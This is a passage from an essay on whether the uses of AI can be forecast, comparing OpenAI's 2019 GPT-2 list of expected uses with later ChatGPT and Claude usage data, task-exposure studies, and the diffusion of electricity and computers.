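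Human raters, and separately GPT-4, judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. They distinguished tasks for which the model alone would be enough from tasks that would also need software built around it. Suppose an occupation has 20 equally important tasks, of which 4 need only the model and 6 more also need the software. Its exposure is 20 percent if only the first group counts, 50 percent if both groups count fully, and 35 percent if the software-dependent tasks count at half weight.

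Eloundou and her colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations where at least half were. They estimated that workers could do about 15 percent of all tasks much faster with the model alone, and around half with additional software. Most of the estimated potential therefore depended on complementary technologies, many of which the raters had to imagine. Exposure also measures what the technology can do, so a high score doesn't show that employers will adopt it or that customers will accept it.

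More recent work relies less on such guesses. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a test called GDPval. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote its tasks, based on their real work. Other experts then compared an AI model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the professional's in slightly under half of the comparisons.

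That is better evidence of what AI can do than a rater's opinion, but any such test favours tasks that people can specify and grade. Narayanan and Kapoor make this criticism of benchmarks in general. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but they consider this very weak evidence that it could practise law, because much of a lawyer's work has no single correct answer.

### What a list of tasks leaves out

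A list of existing tasks can't include products and needs that don't exist yet. In the 1880s, a naval officer who wrote down everything sailors did might have predicted electric lights and electric signalling, but not the jamming of enemy radio, since nobody had a radio. No survey of work in the 1970s would have listed the Walkman. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheaper and people move on to other work, some of it new. Even a complete list would therefore go out of date as AI spread.

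The list may also be a poor guide to where the largest gains will come from. Ding and Dafoe explain that factory owners gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The main gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor, which required a new way of distributing power. A task-exposure study could have identified the steam engine as replaceable and still missed most of the benefit. An existing technology can even narrow what people expect of a new one, as the telegraph did with radio for Marconi and canals did with the first railways.

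So the substitution argument shows that we are not completely ignorant about the early uses of AI. It gives much weaker grounds for predicting which uses will be the most valuable, or what people will do with AI once they stop using it as a replacement for something else.

### Two limits on the essay's reach

Nearly all of Rosenberg's cases are successes, but success is unusual. Mokyr noted in his reply that 70 percent of new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within a year. Rosenberg's cases can show that successful technologies surprise people, but not whether a new technology will succeed. The essay is therefore not evidence about whether AI will transform the economy or disappoint.

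Most of the mistakes Rosenberg describes are also underestimates. The experts on gas turbines expected too little, and so did Watson and the lawyers at Bell Labs. If forecasters today make the same kind of mistake about AI, its effects will be larger than they expect. The slow spread of electricity gives sceptics some support, but only about the timing of the effects, not their eventual size.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) compares technological development to crossing a foggy forest where boulders block some paths. Experts who called flight impossible had overlooked a path, but forecasters can also overlook boulders. Nearly all of Rosenberg's stories are about overlooked paths, so a sceptic has to look elsewhere for examples of overlooked obstacles.

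## Were the uses of foundation models foreseen?

Foundation models are AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt or prompt for many different tasks. They allow a fairer test of Rosenberg's thesis than the telephone or the laser, because some developers published a list of expected uses when they announced a model, and companies have since measured what people do with such models. Rosenberg looks right if most of the later use falls outside the list, and the forecasters look right otherwise. Nobody can adjust the list after seeing the outcome, but one list is only one case.

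### OpenAI's list of 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists writing assistants, more capable dialogue agents, translation between languages and better speech recognition as things people could use such models to create. It also lists malicious uses, which are misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing. Neither list includes programming. OpenAI added that there might be other malicious uses it could not yet anticipate.

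By July 2019, a tool called Deep TabNine was using GPT-2 to suggest the next piece of a programmer's code, as OpenAI recorded in an update that August. Its developer, a former OpenAI intern, trained it on about two million files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI was then withholding the largest version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) notes that Deep TabNine used a smaller version that was already public.

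In November 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues) included a table of the uses of GPT-2 that OpenAI had seen so far, with code completion at the top. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, also put code completion first among the benefits of language models.

The omission is weak evidence that OpenAI's staff had never thought of programming, since nobody would offer a list of four as complete. It better supports Rosenberg's advice to let many people explore a technology, because someone outside the company found a major use within five months, using a small model that anyone could download. But completing a line of code is far simpler than the work of today's coding agents, which read and change whole files and run tests on their own.

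The predictions of malicious use are harder to check. Solaiman and colleagues monitored forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. They found talk of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and concluded that less skilled attackers were not as immediate a threat as OpenAI had thought. They admitted that they could not see much of what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and nine months is a short test period. Studies of ordinary usage don't help much either, since the label "writing" covers both phishing emails and honest advertisements.

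### What people do with the models

The most detailed evidence on how ChatGPT is used comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji, David Deming and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, they analysed 1.5 million conversations. They included only consumer accounts, not business ones. An AI model sorted individual messages into 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the researchers checked its labels against human judgments.

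| Use | Share of ChatGPT messages | On OpenAI's 2019 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring | 28.3% | Only as dialogue |
| Writing and editing, without translation | 23.6% | Yes |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | Only as dialogue |
| Translation | 4.5% | Yes |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | No |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | Only as dialogue |

Smaller topics, such as making images, account for the rest. By mid-2025, 73 percent of messages had nothing to do with work.

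Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has different customers and counts differently. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) used a classifier to label the main output of each conversation in Claude's chat product and in Cowork, which takes on longer tasks. Explanations made up 17 percent of these outputs, documents and reports 15 percent, guidance 11 percent, and code and other technical work about a sixth. Anthropic did not give the total number of conversations.

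For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled one million conversations from a week in February, drawn from Claude's website and its interface for developers, and this time matched them to occupations. Computer and mathematical work made up 35 percent of use on the website. The two results needn't conflict, since a programmer who asks why some code fails may receive an explanation but no code.

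Neither figure includes Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic says the tool's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so programming's 4 percent share of ChatGPT messages greatly understates its importance. Technical help, the broader category that includes programming, fell from nearly 12 percent of ChatGPT messages to about 5 percent within a year. Programmers may have gone elsewhere, just as Anthropic saw coding move from its website to its developer interface.

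A count of messages is also a poor measure of their value. In work conversations with Claude, building an app took more than three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the median conversation.

### How much of this was on the list?

How much of ChatGPT's use OpenAI foresaw depends on what counts as a "dialogue agent". On the narrowest reading, only writing and translation match OpenAI's list, and they account for 28 percent of ChatGPT messages. If dialogue includes asking for facts, advice or comfort, the share rises to about 80 percent. Because ChatGPT is itself a dialogue agent, a generous reading could include all messages, even those about programming. The list also includes speech recognition, which a study of chat messages doesn't measure.

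On the generous reading, the forecast is useless, since no pattern of ChatGPT use could have contradicted it. But nobody could have predicted every detail, so it would be silly to fault OpenAI for leaving specific habits off its list. Anthropic found, for example, that people ask Claude for recipes most often around 6 p.m. and for advice about sleep around 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Much of the personal creative writing is fan fiction.

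To count as foresight, a forecast should be detailed enough that somebody would have acted differently after reading it. A publisher who read in 2019 that writing assistants were coming had fair warning. A school that read about better dialogue agents had little reason to rethink its homework, though teaching and tutoring make up about 10 percent of ChatGPT messages. By that standard, OpenAI foresaw help with writing and translation, foresaw chatbots without saying what people would ask them, and missed programming and tutoring.

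The announcement also shows how easily people can overlook a use for a capability they know about. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 could answer questions in a rudimentary way without training for that task. It presented this as a test result and left question answering off the list of uses. Six years later, more than a fifth of ChatGPT messages came from people seeking information.

### The transformer, graphics chips and ChatGPT

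GPT-2 and its successors use the transformer, a neural network design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. It then scores how relevant the other words in the passage are to that word and blends in their numbers according to those scores. As a result, "bank" gets different numbers near "river" than near "loan". Repeating this many times lets the model pick up more abstract features of the text.

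Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer for machine translation and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Translation requires knowing a word's context, and so does writing essays or answering questions. The transformer therefore resembles the steam engine, which was invented to pump water out of mines and later put to many other uses. The comparison is imperfect because the transformer's inventors expected it to work on other tasks. Their 2017 paper announced plans to try it on images, audio and video, though it didn't describe anything like ChatGPT.

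Training large transformers also required a complementary technology, the graphics chip. Engineers had developed these chips to draw images in video games, which involves many simple calculations at once, and neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) compares a $349 chip from 2007, which could perform 0.3 trillion calculations a second, with a $299 chip from 2024 that could perform 15.1 trillion. The price of each trillion calculations per second fell from about $1,160 to about $20.

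The laser needed better optical fibre. AI researchers, by contrast, could already buy the complementary technology they needed, graphics cards, whose improvement had been paid for by people who played games. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model, on two gaming cards. They wrote that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. Their forecast of capabilities was excellent, but it didn't cover what the better models would be used for.

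OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", partly to collect feedback. John Schulman, one of its developers, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that he had expected it to gain a following but not to become so popular. His colleague Jan Leike said in the same article that programmers had been able to use much the same models for almost a year.

OpenAI had adjusted the model to suit what people wanted and had made it much easier to access. Earlier users mostly had to write Python programs or use a website called the OpenAI Playground, as Baily and colleagues describe, whereas anyone could type a question into ChatGPT. ChatGPT resembles the Walkman, whose main components also existed before anyone noticed how many people would want the product. But OpenAI had listed dialogue agents more than three years earlier, so it had foreseen the use, although it misjudged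 the demand.

### Is AI spreading faster than electricity?

People who can't name a technology's uses may still try to predict how long those uses will take to arrive. Ding and Dafoe, for instance, based their prediction of a long military delay on the history of electricity. Rosenberg reported that only 25 percent of American factories used electric power in 1910, almost thirty years after the dynamo came into use, and that 75 percent did twenty years later. The gain in measured productivity became clear only in the 1920s.

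Many factory owners put off the change because their existing plants still had years of life left. The early adopters were mainly industries building their first plants, such as tobacco and electrical machinery.

Soete objected in 1996 that only faith could justify applying electricity's forty-year delay to computers. The price of processing information was falling faster than the price of electricity had. Citing the economist Jack Triplett, he added that any simple model of diffusion would predict that computers would spread much faster than the dynamo. With productivity still growing slowly, he argued, promises of later gains were becoming harder to believe. American productivity growth picked up soon afterwards, but his objection to using electricity's timetable for computers is still a good one.

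Estimates of how far AI has spread vary widely. The US Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, found that about 17 percent used AI in March 2026. The consultancy McKinsey had put the figure at 88 percent the previous November, but its respondents came heavily from large corporations. Baily and colleagues, who compare the two surveys, think the difference in samples probably explains much of the gap.

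Surveys of workers differ too. Gallup found that 50 percent of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily. Pew Research Center reported in September 2025 that 21 percent used it for at least some of their work.

By the Census figure, the share of firms using AI three years after ChatGPT is about two-thirds of the share of factories that used electricity after its first thirty years. This comparison favors AI, because a firm can count as a user after making small changes, while a factory that ran on electricity had changed how it powered its machines. The count could also start with AlexNet in 2012, which would add ten years, but AI would still be well ahead of electricity. Anthropic (2025) attributes AI's speed partly to the computers and networks that people already had.

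The evidence on productivity is weaker. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) cite field studies in which call-centre workers became 14 percent more productive with an AI assistant and programmers finished tasks 56 percent faster. They also cite a McKinsey survey in which 80 percent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. In spring 2026 they still considered the effect on overall labour productivity uncertain.

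Baily and colleagues do expect productivity to grow faster in future, based on the type of invention generative AI appears to be. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while workplaces were adopting it. If such an invention adds 10 percent to output per worker over ten years, annual growth is about one percentage point higher for those years and then returns to its earlier rate. The dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and led to further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more efficient. Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. Rosenberg could have accepted a forecast like this because it doesn't require anyone to name the technology's uses. The forecast also doesn't give a date for the faster growth.

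Some of the benefit may never appear in productivity statistics. Soete thought official figures understated growth partly because they left out consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay. Most ChatGPT messages are not about work, and someone who gets free help with a recipe may be better off without adding anything to measured output.
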